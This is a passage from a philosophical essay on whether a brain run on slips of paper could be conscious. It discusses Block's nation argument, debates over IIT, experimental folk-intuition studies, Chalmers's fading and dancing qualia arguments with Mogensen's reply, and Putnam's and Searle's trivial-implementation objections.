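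Block also points out that somebody designed the little men's system to mimic us, while nobody designed us to mimic anything. Pain is a good explanation when you scream and wince, but when the little men's robot does so, Block thinks the better explanation is that its designers wanted it to behave as you do. He regards it as crude behaviourism to say that the subtlety of its behaviour is enough to settle the matter.

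He is right that screams alone prove little in a system built to scream. But a designer's intentions explain why a mechanism exists, not what it does. A wheel-for-wheel copy of a working mill still grinds flour. Functionalists think pain is like grinding in this respect, and Block doubts it, so knowing why a copy was built can't settle their disagreement. The point about mimicry doesn't apply to actual nations, since nobody built one to match a brain.

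### Copernicus and the thermometer

Tononi and Aaronson disagreed in public about whether a theory of consciousness may overrule common sense. Aaronson had argued that IIT is refuted because it implies that a large enough error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than any human. In a 14-page rebuttal, Tononi accepted this implication and even extended it to a plain grid of logic gates. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi also objected to appealing to common sense at all. People found it obvious for millennia that the Sun goes round the Earth, until Copernicus showed that they were wrong. Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should likewise have to fit the facts, whatever we find obvious.

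Aaronson answers that the example comes from a later stage of inquiry than we have reached. Science overturns an intuition only after people agree about what they are measuring. People are still trying to agree on what "consciousness" means, and until they do, they can rely only on clear cases.

He illustrates this with continuous functions, which are, roughly, those whose graphs have no jumps. The function x² is clearly continuous, but the floor function, which rounds every number down, is not, because it jumps at each whole number. If somebody proposed a definition on which the floor function was continuous and x² was discontinuous only at 17.5 and 42, we would say that the definition had failed to capture what we meant by "continuous", not that we had discovered something surprising about x². A definition can still surprise us in more exotic cases. The function x sin(1/x) swings up and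 down infinitely often as x approaches zero, yet it counts as continuous under the standard definition. We accept that result because the definition gets the plain cases right.

Temperature works the same way. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would throw it out, because we use "heat" to mean whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Physicists now define temperature through the motion of molecules, which is not an everyday idea, but Aaronson points out that their definition would never have counted as a definition of temperature if it had made ice hotter than boiling water.

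His clear cases of consciousness include you when you are not under anaesthetic, most other people, and many animals, though probably to a lesser degree. He counts rocks, walls, error-correcting codes and Microsoft Word as clearly not conscious. He treats fetuses, coma patients, fish and hypothetical AI systems as hard cases, where we might need a theory to find the answer. He is more confident that his toaster is unconscious than he is of any of the postulates from which Tononi derives IIT.

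The comparison with thermometers fits half of this list. We can check a proposed measure of consciousness against people who are awake and people under anaesthetic, because those who were awake can tell us about it. Once a measure has passed such tests, we may be able to use it to correct our intuitions elsewhere, as we used thermometers to correct the impression that a tiled floor is colder than the rug on it. For rocks and toasters we have no reports to check against, and it is less clear that they help to fix the meaning of the word. Schwitzgebel doesn't mention them when he explains what he means by "consciousness" on 80,000 Hours. He points to seeing, the pain of a stubbed toe and silently singing "Happy Birthday", and contrasts these with things in you that you do not experience, such as changes in your blood pressure. If someone who learned the word that way claimed that rocks are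 conscious, the claim would be very implausible but we would understand it, whereas someone who says that boiling water is colder than ice seems to be misusing the word "cold".

So Aaronson's claim about meaning is doubtful when applied to rocks, but he needs only his comparison of confidence. If a theory implies that a wall of logic gates is conscious, and our reasons for accepting the theory are weaker than our reasons for denying that the wall feels anything, we should give up the theory. Tononi would have to show that the evidence for IIT outweighs our reasons for thinking the wall feels nothing.

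The philosopher Adam Pautz takes a more permissive view. In *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, an exchange collected by the journalist John Horgan, he says that if a theory of consciousness fits the data and is more elegant than its rivals, perhaps we should accept it despite its weird predictions, as we do in physics. He objects to IIT because he can't tell what some of its predictions mean, an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about grids. IIT implies that a grid with ten times your Φ has ten times your amount of consciousness, and he doubts that anyone has explained what such an amount would be.

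A paper brain belongs with the hard cases on Aaronson's list. "Paper isn't conscious" sounds as safe as "walls aren't conscious" because the paper we know, in notebooks and newspapers, does nothing. Charcoal and water aren't conscious either, yet a brain consists largely of carbon compounds and water. Aaronson himself allows that a Word macro could conceivably be conscious if it passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. A paper brain would pass too, if somebody had the patience to wait for its answers, and it would also match a brain's inner workings. Anyone who follows Aaronson's method should therefore first find a theory that gets the clear cases right and then accept what it implies about the paper brain. Three slips of paper are much closer to the toaster, so on this method a theory that implies that they have experience needs further defence.

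### Asking people who are not philosophers

The argument from clear cases assumes that people broadly agree about them, and Block's appeal to absurdity assumes that people other than philosophers see the absurdity too. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested something close to these assumptions in 2008 by asking people about a fictional company called Acme. In the experiments, which Sytsma and Machery describe in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, participants rated ten sentences from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed beliefs, intentions and similar states to Acme, such as wanting to change its corporate image, and their average ratings ran from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five ascribed states that philosophers associate with experience, such as excruciating pain or vividly imagining a purple square, and their average ratings ran from 2.1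 to 4.7.

Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and withhold it from groups because of what groups are made of. To find out which physical features matter, they asked about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. Participants rated whether the chair could feel happy or sad at an average of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme Corporation. Since a chair looks nothing like a human, Knobe and Prinz suggested that people specifically resist attributing consciousness to agents made up of other agents.

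Sytsma and Machery see a simpler explanation. People may find "Acme is feeling great joy" weird because a company can't smile or do the other things joyful people do. A magic chair that thinks and complains is much easier to imagine behaving happily. They tested this on 73 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Fifty-one rated Knobe and Prinz's ten sentences and produced a similar split, with averages of 1.6 to 4.0 for the experiential states and 5.6 to 6.5 for the others. The other 22 rated sentences about behaviour. They found it natural to say that Acme was suing a competitor (6.2) and weird to say that it was eating a burrito with hot sauce (1.2). The two gaps are similar in size, and people don't need a concept of phenomenal consciousness to recognise that companies can't eat.

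Knobe and Prinz had another result that this explanation doesn't cover. People accepted that Acme "regrets its recent decision" but not that it "is feeling regret", which suggests that the word "feeling" put them off. Sytsma and Machery noticed that the accepted sentences also included what the regret was about, and they moved this information to the sentences with "feeling". They then tested 48 people with a story in which a stockbroker describes depression as a drop in activity that gives time for reflection, and says that Acme is in such a state. The average ratings were as follows.

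| Experiment | State | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Prinz | Regret | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Knobe and Prinz | Upset | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Sytsma and Machery, details moved | Regret | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Sytsma and Machery, details moved | Upset | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Sytsma and Machery, stockbroker | Depressed | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Moving the details reversed the pattern, although neither of the new differences was statistically significant. This experiment shows that the details matter, but it has the same flaw as the original because the two sentences in each pair still differ in more than the word "feeling". For example, "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a sentence. The stockbroker experiment is a cleaner test because it changed only that word. It found no difference, but with 48 people it had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a large effect and a lower chance of detecting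 a small one.

Knobe later described work in which people judged the mental states of God and of Google. They credited both with a wide range of mental states but were reluctant to say that either could truly feel. This counts against the idea that people hesitate to attribute feeling to an agent because it is made up of other agents, since few believers think of God that way. It fits better with the suggestion that people look for a body that can show pain.

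The reaction also varies between cultures. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, reproduces parts of a 2010 paper of the same name by the philosophers Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian, who wanted to weaken Block's appeal to intuition. They compared people in the United States and Hong Kong. People in both places were reluctant to ascribe feelings to groups, but the difference between what they said about groups and about individuals was significantly smaller in Hong Kong. The paper connects this with earlier findings by Kashima and colleagues that East Asian participants are more inclined than Western ones to see a group as an agent, and therefore as a single thing.

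Variation like this is a reason for Block to be less confident, but it doesn't show that people in Hong Kong are nearer the truth. Huebner and his co-authors warn that a widespread tendency to ascribe minds to groups wouldn't prove that groups have them. *Zombie Intuitions* makes a similar point about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no experiences. Its experiments look for framing effects, which are changes in people's judgments caused by changes in wording. Such effects show only that the judgments are unreliable. Deciding which of two conflicting judgments to keep requires an explanation of the bias behind them, and nobody has yet given one that would tell us whether Americans ascribe too few feelings to groups or people in Hong Kong ascribe too many.

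The words used in these experiments pose a further problem. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* uses counts from large collections of English to show that "consciousness" is not an everyday term. Of 21,011 uses in one collection, roughly 13,000 come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many others mean being awake. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations with children and adolescents, Reuter found a single use of such a term, by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit, against 4,348 uses of "hurt". Experimenters therefore ask about pain or joy. But when Reuter and Sytsma told people about a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over, 70.2% said that he has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it. If many people use "pain" for something in the body that can go unfelt, their refusal to ascribe pain to a company may have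 little to do with whether they think it has experiences.

The surveys are of limited use for the question about paper, mainly because Acme is an ordinary company. None of these participants judged a system that worked like a brain, as Block's nation is meant to. Sytsma and Machery argue that a proper test has to compare things that people think behave and function alike, and they propose comparing a simple robot with a human. By that standard, we can learn from the surveys how people react to the idea of a company with feelings, but hardly anything about how they would react to a brain on paper, let alone whether they would be right.

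### Being consistent about oddity

Anyone who gives little weight to a conclusion's oddity has to do so consistently, and Tononi's critics accuse him of failing to. In his rebuttal, he counts it in favour of IIT that the theory implies that the cerebellum isn't conscious. The cerebellum has some 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, yet removing it hardly affects our consciousness. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious. It might have a rich experience of its own, separate from ours, which surgeons destroy without anybody noticing. If that suggestion is too silly to consider, then so is a conscious grid, which Aaronson finds far harder to believe in.

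Tononi could retreat to the narrower claim that IIT correctly identifies which parts of the brain contribute to the experiences people report. This claim doesn't rest on intuitions about what is absurd, because patients who have lost their cerebellum can tell us that they are still conscious. But it wouldn't support IIT's claim that the cerebellum on its own feels nothing.

Schwitzgebel finds the same inconsistency elsewhere in Tononi's work. Tononi holds that when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. He argues for this partly on the grounds that it would be absurd for a group consciousness to emerge from two people talking. Schwitzgebel can't see why someone who accepts that a photodiode is slightly conscious should object to a conversation being slightly more so.

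As mentioned earlier, defenders of conscious paper can't dismiss panpsychism, and with it the idea of conscious electrons, merely because it is strange. But this constraint applies only to some of them, depending on why they discount the strangeness of paper. Someone who distrusts our reaction to the paper brain only because nobody can picture 10¹⁷ updates can still count strangeness against panpsychism, since an electron doesn't have a huge number of parts for us to overlook. But someone who distrusts the reaction because no matter, including our own brains, ever looks capable of feeling has a reason that also applies to electrons. They need another objection to panpsychism, such as the lack of evidence for it.

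## Replacing a brain with slips of paper, part by part

Under Block's rule, we can accept that a nation or a paper brain has experiences, however absurd that seems, if there is a good argument for the theory that implies it. Chalmers (1996) tries to give such an argument in *The Conscious Mind*. He imagines other parts taking over from a brain's neurons one at a time, and asks what would happen to the person's experience along the way. Mogensen (2024), who criticizes the argument in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, still considers it perhaps the strongest argument that experience doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

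### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers calls the principle mentioned earlier organizational invariance. Under this principle, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system can behave and is disposed to behave. Describing a brain as two hemispheres that affect each other is too coarse, because a simple two-part device could fit that description without behaving anything like a person. Chalmers mostly works at the level of neurons, though he thinks a coarser level might be enough and doesn't rule out that we need a finer one. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since your sleeping twin doesn't share your waking experiences.

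The principle is a claim about the laws of nature. We can describe without contradiction a plate that flies upwards when dropped in a vacuum on a planet's surface, but the laws of nature rule it out. Chalmers thinks they also rule out an unconscious system with the same organization as you, even though we can conceive of one. He is a dualist and calls his view nonreductive functionalism, but he notes that ordinary functionalists can use his arguments too.

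The principle doesn't imply that a paper system could be conscious. As Mogensen points out, the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only nerve tissue to have the organization that consciousness needs. Anyone who applies it to paper also has to show that paper can have that organization.

One reason Chalmers gives for the principle is simplicity. He knows from his own case that a certain kind of organization comes with experience. His case would also fit a law that required Australian nationality as well as the organization, or a position within a hundred million miles of a star, but nobody takes such laws seriously. He thinks a law that requires cells, or excludes systems with little people inside, is just as arbitrary, like a version of Newton's third law with an exception for objects made of gold.

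This argument is too quick, because the chemistry of cells, unlike nationality, plays a part in how a brain works. The law "certain living tissue has experiences" is also no more complicated than "certain organizations have experiences". Chalmers admits that the argument is somewhat tentative and offers the replacement of neurons as a more concrete one.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers imagines you at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms in front of you, shouting fans all around and a throbbing headache. He assumes that a silicon copy of you, called Robot, could have the same organization as you but feel nothing, in order to show that this assumption leads to problems.

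A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip. The chip responds to electrical and chemical signals with the same signals the neuron would have sent, so the rest of your brain works as before. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can communicate digitally, so only the connections between chips and living neurons still need chemicals. The surgeon continues until no neurons are left. At every stage you have the same organization, and you talk and act as you would have without the surgery.

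If Robot feels nothing, your experience must have disappeared at some point in this series, either all at once or gradually over many stages.

If experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would end a rich field of experience, and we could turn the whole field on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth. If we replaced that neuron a few molecules at a time, a few molecules would make the difference between rich experience and none. Chalmers objects that any particular point for the jump would be arbitrary, and that no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Tiny causes do have huge effects in the weather, but he says that even in such systems the effect varies continuously with the cause. There would then be intermediate causes with intermediate effects, so experience would fade after all.

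If consciousness faded along the series, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. Where you see bright red, Joe sees pale pink. He hears the roar of a crowd as a distant rumble and feels a headache as a very mild twinge. But Joe has the same functional organization as you, so he still exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise and his head. He is sincere, reasons as well as you do and has no psychiatric disorder, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out.

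Chalmers sees no contradiction in this, but he finds it very implausible. In the cases we know, rational people who are paying attention can judge roughly what their experience is like. Experience fades when we fall asleep, but we don't go on believing that we are wide awake and having vivid experiences.

Searle suggested that somebody in Joe's position might notice the loss. In his example, you realize that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice telling the doctors that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that there is no place in the brain for this panic. The remaining neurons are doing what they would do in an intact brain, where they support thoughts about basketball, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are panicking. Chalmers seems right, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

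If experience neither vanishes suddenly nor fades, it remains, and Robot has it too.

Chalmers allows that experience might come in degrees and objects only to what the cases in the middle would be like. His argument therefore avoids the mistake of removing one grain at a time from a heap of sand to prove that a single grain is a heap. His reasoning also doesn't show that a giant lookup table is conscious. There is no obvious way to turn a brain into a lookup table by small steps that all preserve its behaviour, and the systems along the way would not have to share your judgments.

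Chalmers grants that if we gradually replaced a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the result would no longer digest anything. Digestion would either stop suddenly or fade, and neither seems bizarre, because a stomach has no beliefs about whether it is digesting. Replacing Joe's brain is different because he has beliefs about his experience, and the argument depends on the premise that those beliefs could not plausibly be so wrong.

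### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from yours. Perhaps Robot sees blue where you see red. The people in the middle of the series might then see colours between the two, without being wrong about how vivid their experience was. Chalmers therefore needs a different argument to show that Robot's experiences are the same as yours.

He divides the series into stages, with another tenth of the brain replaced at each. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to take us from one to the other, so there must be two neighbouring stages whose experiences differ noticeably. Suppose you are at one of these stages, and a man called Bill is at the next. The surgeon installs a copy of the silicon circuit that Bill has and you lack, and adds a switch that connects either this circuit or your corresponding neurons to the rest of your brain.

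When the surgeon flips the switch, you become like Bill in every way that matters, so the apple on your desk looks blue instead of red. But the new circuit affects the rest of your brain exactly as the old one did, so you aren't startled, your attention doesn't shift, and you say nothing. The surgeon can flip the switch back and forth, making the colours "dance" in front of you while you stare at the apple and notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake. He adds that if it were possible, it could be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in our brains change constantly while the organization stays the same.

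The argument also applies to absent qualia, because the switch could take you from a vivid experience to a faint one. Chalmers acknowledges a few gaps. The argument doesn't rule out tiny differences in experience, such as between dark red and a slightly darker red, or changes at the edge of vision that you aren't paying attention to. It also doesn't cover comparisons between systems with different histories, or swaps between circuits that run at very different speeds. He thinks it would be arbitrary for experience to depend on organization in every case except these.

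Chalmers also says that somebody could in principle have the operation and would report an unchanging red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But the design of the switch guarantees that report whether or not the colour changes, so the report can't be evidence for either view. This also weakens the thought experiment, because you notice a change by comparing what you see now with what you remember, and the surgeon has made sure that this comparison gives the same result it would have given anyway. Someone who believes that experience depends on material will expect you to miss the change. Chalmers can still say that this view separates experience from judgment to a surprising degree, but he could say that about Joe too. According to Mogensen, Chalmers used to think the dancing argument was the stronger of the two and has since changed his mind.

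### From neurons to slips of paper

Chalmers gets from the silicon brain to Block's nation in stages. He expands the brain until it covers many square miles and slows it down so that each chip receives signals at a rate a person could manage. People then replace the chips one at a time, and radio links can connect the whole system to a body. The organization never changes, so each stage raises the same question of whether experience vanishes, fades or stays.

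He gets to paper in his answer to Searle's room. He begins with a Chinese speaker looking at a juicy red apple, and tiny demons replace the speaker's neurons one at a time. Each demon receives signals from its neighbours, works out how the neuron would have responded, and passes on the result. Eventually billions of demons fill the skull. (If that seems too crowded, Chalmers allows them to work outside the skull by radio.)

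One demon then takes over the jobs of two neighbours and records each neuron's state on a slip of paper where that neuron used to be. More demons leave and the rest take on more work, until one demon remains with billions of tiny slips. It dashes around the skull, updating each slip according to the neighbouring slips and the input from the senses.

We can follow the same process with the three slips described earlier. Three people could each remember one mark. In every round, each would ask the other two for their marks and apply the rule. If one person left, another would have two marks to remember and could write each on a slip. When only one person remained, that person would be a clerk with three slips, and the marks would still change according to the same rule.

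Chalmers concludes from the fading and dancing arguments that the system of slips sees the apple as red and understands Chinese just as the original speaker did. He had already described a shorter version in 1995, in which the causal organization survives "only among a system of marks on paper".

Chalmers places these experiences in the changes among the slips, not in the demon, because the changes among the slips correspond to the changes among the neurons. The mark on one slip affects what appears on others, so the slips are more than a heap of symbols, and if we sped up the process we would see activity that matched the brain's. The demon only carries the influence from slip to slip, and a lookup table could do its job.

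Chalmers is right about the demon, and his series of replacements weakens the impression that a paper brain is just a stack of sheets. But he assumes that influence through a demon is of the right kind, and whether it is remains part of the problem of implementation.

The copy may not have to be perfect. Chalmers thinks small changes in organization would preserve experience, as long as the person stayed rational and kept mostly the same beliefs about that experience. Real clerks would make mistakes, so if the argument needed a perfect match, it would apply to hardly any paper system anyone could run.

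### Could Joe simply be wrong?

Block has less reason than most to be shocked by Joe, since he already accepts that a copy of you could believe it had a headache and feel nothing. Chalmers agrees that a complete mistake of that kind may be easier to accept, because no conscious subject is making it. Joe is harder to accept because he has experiences and misjudges them.

Mogensen reports a more recent objection from Block, who argues that something is wrong with Joe because the processes Joe uses to examine his experience are malfunctioning badly. Chalmers says Joe is in perfect working order because he has the same organization as you, but this assumes that only organization matters to whether those processes are working, which Block denies. Mogensen thinks Block has a point, though he wouldn't be surprised if somebody could repair Chalmers's argument.

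Some real people also make mistakes like Joe's. Patients with Anton syndrome insist that they can see, although their visual cortex no longer works. Chalmers replies that these patients aren't fully rational, whereas Joe is. That difference is real, but it narrows Chalmers's premise to the claim that no rational person whose thinking is unimpaired could be so wrong.

All the evidence for this premise comes from people whose brains are made entirely of living tissue. Even if experience depended on that tissue, these people's judgments would still match their experiences, so the evidence doesn't show whether Joe's judgments would match his when half his brain is silicon. The premise may still be the more natural guess, since it would be convenient if we could trust our judgments about experience wherever our thinking is sound. But someone with independent reasons to believe that experience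 is biological could reasonably reject it.

### Vagueness and holism

Mogensen wants to resist the argument without accepting that Joe is so badly mistaken. He asks us to suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity in a brain, much as water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity, because "brain" is a vague word, like "heap".

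Suppose we could reasonably draw the line for what counts as a brain anywhere between 40% and 60% living tissue. Joe then definitely has your full, bright experience of the game at 70%, and definitely has no experience at 30%. At 50%, he has a brain on half of the acceptable ways of drawing the line, so on some theories of vagueness it is half true that he has your experience. He doesn't definitely have a fainter experience at any stage, so nobody in the series definitely sees pink while believing that it is bright red. We also can't truly say of any particular neuron that its loss ended the experience.

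Chalmers doubts that experience can have borderline cases. Mogensen answers that humans evolved from single cells by tiny steps, and that a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one would be incredible. He is confident about this part of his reply.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries, and that we don't know where they are. On that view, there is one neuron whose replacement ends Joe's experience. Mogensen thinks they can accept this. He compares it to writing a sentence about somebody's bright yellow socks again and again in ever fainter pencil. The writing fades, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until there is no sentence left. The brain might likewise become a worse and worse vehicle for an experience whose colours stay bright until the end.

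The comparison with fading pencil marks makes a sudden end easier to accept, but the marks become unreadable because the page loses graphite. Nothing in Joe's head weakens in this way, because the chips do everything the neurons did and the rest of his brain can use the information as well as before. Replacing his neurons brings Joe closer to losing his experience only if living tissue matters in itself. Mogensen is addressing people who already find that plausible. He shows that they can reject Chalmers's conclusion without contradicting themselves, but he gives nobody else a reason to agree with them.

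His reply also assumes that the surgeon picks neurons at random. Suppose the surgeon instead starts by replacing all the neurons that handle vision. Most of Joe's brain would still be alive, so one would expect him to keep hearing the crowd and feeling his headache but to see nothing. Yet he would go on describing the uniforms, and we would again have a rational person who is massively wrong about his own experience.

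To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that no part of the brain's activity produces its share of experience by itself. On this view, which he calls neural holism, the activity that handles sound is conscious only as part of an overall pattern that binds sound, sight and the rest together, and only if that whole pattern counts as brain activity. This implies that Joe can't lose his vision and keep his hearing in this way. Either he has the whole original experience, or he has none, or there is no definite answer. People who go blind after damage to the visual cortex are not a counterexample, because their remaining brain activity forms a whole pattern with no visual information in it. Joe's pattern still includes the visual information, but silicon now carries it.

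Mogensen calls the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply, and says he goes back and forth on whether to believe it. In the assumption's favor, it would explain why everything you experience at one moment seems to belong to a single experience, and Chalmers himself accepts, with some caveats, that the whole of an experience comes before its parts.

Mogensen also argues that some of the best evidence against holism would weaken Chalmers's argument too. On the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory, activity in small regions at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. If so, experience may not depend on a pattern that spans the whole brain. But the front of the brain, which is involved in judging visual experiences, might then receive no information about some of them. People with nothing wrong with them could misjudge their experiences, and Joe would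 no longer be so strange.

As Mogensen says, this doesn't refute Chalmers. He concludes that we should be less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious, but doesn't say how much less.

### Does the series ever reach paper?

Many objections to the surgery are easy to answer. One is that a chip has no room for the chemicals it must release, but Chalmers points out that the two systems need to match for only a few seconds, so a tiny supply would be enough. We could also imagine a larger brain with more room.

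A more serious objection is that nothing very unlike a neuron could do a neuron's job. Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), argues that a function limits what kinds of thing can perform it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological states. Cao thinks this is much less likely now that neuroscientists have discovered how many kinds of activity matter in a brain. Mogensen cites Cao on the difficulty of getting neurons and silicon parts to work together properly, but sets that difficulty aside for the sake of argument.

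Paper is also too slow. On the figures used earlier, a brain needs 10¹⁷ updates a second, or about 1.2 million for each of its 86 billion neurons. A clerk who replaced one neuron and made one update a second would take about thirteen days to do what the neuron does in a second, which is too late for the signals to be of use to the living neurons around it. If clerks replaced enough neurons, the person would stop functioning, so the organization would no longer be the same. Size is a smaller problem, because a part too large for the skull could be kept outside it and connected by radio.

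The lone demon couldn't keep up with a living brain either. If it had to update one slip for each neuron a thousand times a second, it would have to make about 86 trillion visits a second. Light travels about 0.0035 millimetres in the time available for each visit, and neurons in a human brain are on average several times further apart than that. Chalmers is making a claim about what the laws of nature allow, so the demon can't outrun light, and the paper system has to run more slowly than a living brain.

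His route to the nation avoids this problem because no living neuron ever has to wait for a person. Chips first replace all the neurons at normal speed. The silicon brain then grows and slows down as a whole, people replace the chips, and finally one clerk with slips replaces the people. If experience faded as the machine slowed, someone partway through would still insist, very slowly, that the uniforms were bright red. People who think experience requires a minimum speed therefore have to accept a mistake like Joe's, just as people who think it requires neurons do. The dancing argument helps less here because the surgeon can't switch between a fast circuit and a slow one. Chalmers replies that we can run the argument on a slowed-down version of the faster system. The only possibility this leaves open is that a change of speed might alter what the experience is like.

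This route still depends on chips that can work beside living neurons. If Cao's doubts about these chips are right, the series fails at its first steps. A complete paper brain might still be possible, because its slips would never have to release a chemical or interact with a living cell. The marks on them would only have to depend on one another in the right way. A brain and a paper system could then have the same organization without there being a gradual route from one to the other.

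Chalmers replies that gradual replacement is presumably possible between some systems, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if organization determined experience for those systems and no others. This is reasonable, but it appeals to simplicity, like the comparison with Newton's law and gold. That comparison did not persuade someone who thinks living tissue matters, and without a gradual route, Chalmers can't use the case of Joe to change that person's mind.

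## When a system really carries out a computation

Suppose somebody prints out the marks on the three slips, one line per round, and gets 100, 011, 011. With a little ingenuity, one can also match the states of a rock to the same sequence. Computational functionalists have to explain why the printout and the rock don't carry out the same computation as the slips. If they can't, their view implies that every object has every experience that a computation could produce.

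### The rock and the wall

By 1988 Putnam had turned against the functionalism he helped to develop. Shagrir reports that Putnam claimed to prove, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton, such as Block's Coke machine, is anything that a finite table of states and transitions describes completely. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect.

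A rock is open in this sense. Light, heat and gravity keep altering it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we note its state at three successive moments, we can call the first "100" and the other two "011". With these labels, the rock has gone through the slips' states in the right order. With more moments and more labels, we could match an hour of somebody's headache. Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was implementing the word-processing program Wordstar.

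Both philosophers used this to criticize the idea that minds are computations. If a rock can carry out any computation under a suitable labelling, carrying out a computation can't be what distinguishes us from rocks.

### The transitions that did not happen

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows that we need a better account of implementation. On his account, whether a system implements a computation depends on what it would have done from other starting points, as well as what it did.

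A clock shows why this matters. We can call its state at one o'clock 100 and its states at two and three o'clock 011. The clock then matches the slips' run as well as the rock does. But the slips' rule covers eight starting patterns, and slips that start at 010, for example, go to 101 and stay there. Calling four o'clock 010 and five o'clock 101 wouldn't fix this, because the clock would then go from 011 at three to 010 at four, whereas slips that show 011 never change. The slips can come to rest in four different patterns, and a clock that always goes through the same hours can match at most one of them. The printout fails too, because if somebody changes its first line to 010, the second line still reads 011 instead of 101.

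This condition alone is too easy to meet. The clock can meet it with a dial that has eight settings, one for each starting pattern, and a chart that assigns a label to every combination of setting and hour. For the 010 setting, the chart assigns 010 to one o'clock and 101 to every later hour. All eight starting patterns then lead to the correct later patterns, although the dial only stays where somebody set it. Chalmers recognized that a clock and a dial are enough to implement any finite automaton without inputs, so Putnam's result survives in a slightly weaker form.

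Chalmers therefore adds a condition about parts. We can treat 010 as a single state or as a state with three components, and he calls an automaton whose states have components a combinatorial-state automaton. A physical system implements one only if it has the matching organization described earlier, with a separate part for each component. The parts must reliably affect one another as the rule requires for every combination of their states, including combinations that never occur. The clock with the knob fails because no part of it corresponds to slip two. You can find slip two's mark only by reading the hour and the knob together and then consulting the chart.

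Splitting a state into components makes an automaton much harder to find in nature, though it doesn't let the automaton compute anything new, as Chalmers says in a passage that *Causal Topology* (2019) quotes. Suppose a device has three two-state parts, and each of its eight overall states leads to a next state picked at random. Even if we can choose which part stands for which slip and which of its states counts as a 1, the chance that the device follows the slips' rule is only about one in 8.4 million. With a thousand slips, the device would have to get 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) starting patterns right.

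The working slips pass Chalmers's test if we count the clerk as part of the system. Slips left in a drawer don't carry out a computation. Earlier we left open whether one slip can affect another in the right way if a person has to read the first and write on the second. On Chalmers's account it can, because he requires causes to be reliable but doesn't say they must be direct. Neurons also affect one another through intermediate steps, such as the release of chemicals. A clerk who followed the rule only when he felt like it would not be reliable enough.

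The philosopher Curtis Brown objects that finite automata with components also have trivial implementations if they have no inputs. One for the slips could use three boxes, each with a clock, a knob and a chart that gives the mark of one slip. The three knobs are always turned to the same setting. The boxes are separate parts and show the right marks from all eight starting patterns, but no box affects another. They stop matching the slips when one knob is turned by itself. If all the knobs are at 000 and somebody turns only the first to 100, the boxes show 100 and then 000, but slips that show 100 go to 011. Chalmers's condition therefore has to cover changes to one part at a time, including changes that the inventor of the labels didn't intend.

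### Whether the labels do the computing

Another reply comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work calculations take. In *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, Manheim (2024) points out that Putnam's trick also works on the whole numbers. If we match the first step of a program to 1, the second to 2 and so on, the numbers count as running the program. But whoever writes the list has to run the program first, so the computing happens in making the list, not in the numbers or the rock.

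The slips need only a short key that lists which component each slip stands for and which mark counts as a 1. This key stays the same however long the clerk works, whereas the rock's chart needs a new entry for every round. To cover one second of a paper brain, the chart would have to include the results of the 10¹⁷ updates assumed earlier, which somebody would have to work out beforehand.

A commenter on Manheim's post objects that the chart does nothing to the rock and needn't exist. Nobody had to write a chart before brains could be conscious, either. This is a good objection to the claim that the computing happened wherever somebody prepared the chart. But the difference in length remains, because even the shortest possible chart for the rock would have to contain the results of the whole run, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Another commenter says that Manheim has ruled out some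 interpretations without explaining how to find the right one. Manheim grants that "refuting" may be too strong a word.

### Whether computation needs an observer

Lerchner argued in 2026 that the trouble with labels affects all computation, including what ordinary computers do. Ma and Kanai, who criticize him in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), say he holds that physics contains continuous changes but no symbols, and that symbols exist only once a thinking agent, the "mapmaker", has sorted those changes into a finite alphabet. One record of a changing voltage could be read as Beethoven's Fifth, the same music backwards and upside down, or a list of stock prices. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it.

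If he is right, ink on a slip is a 1 only because somebody reads it as one, and no amount of calculation on paper could create an experience. The same would be true of every digital computer.

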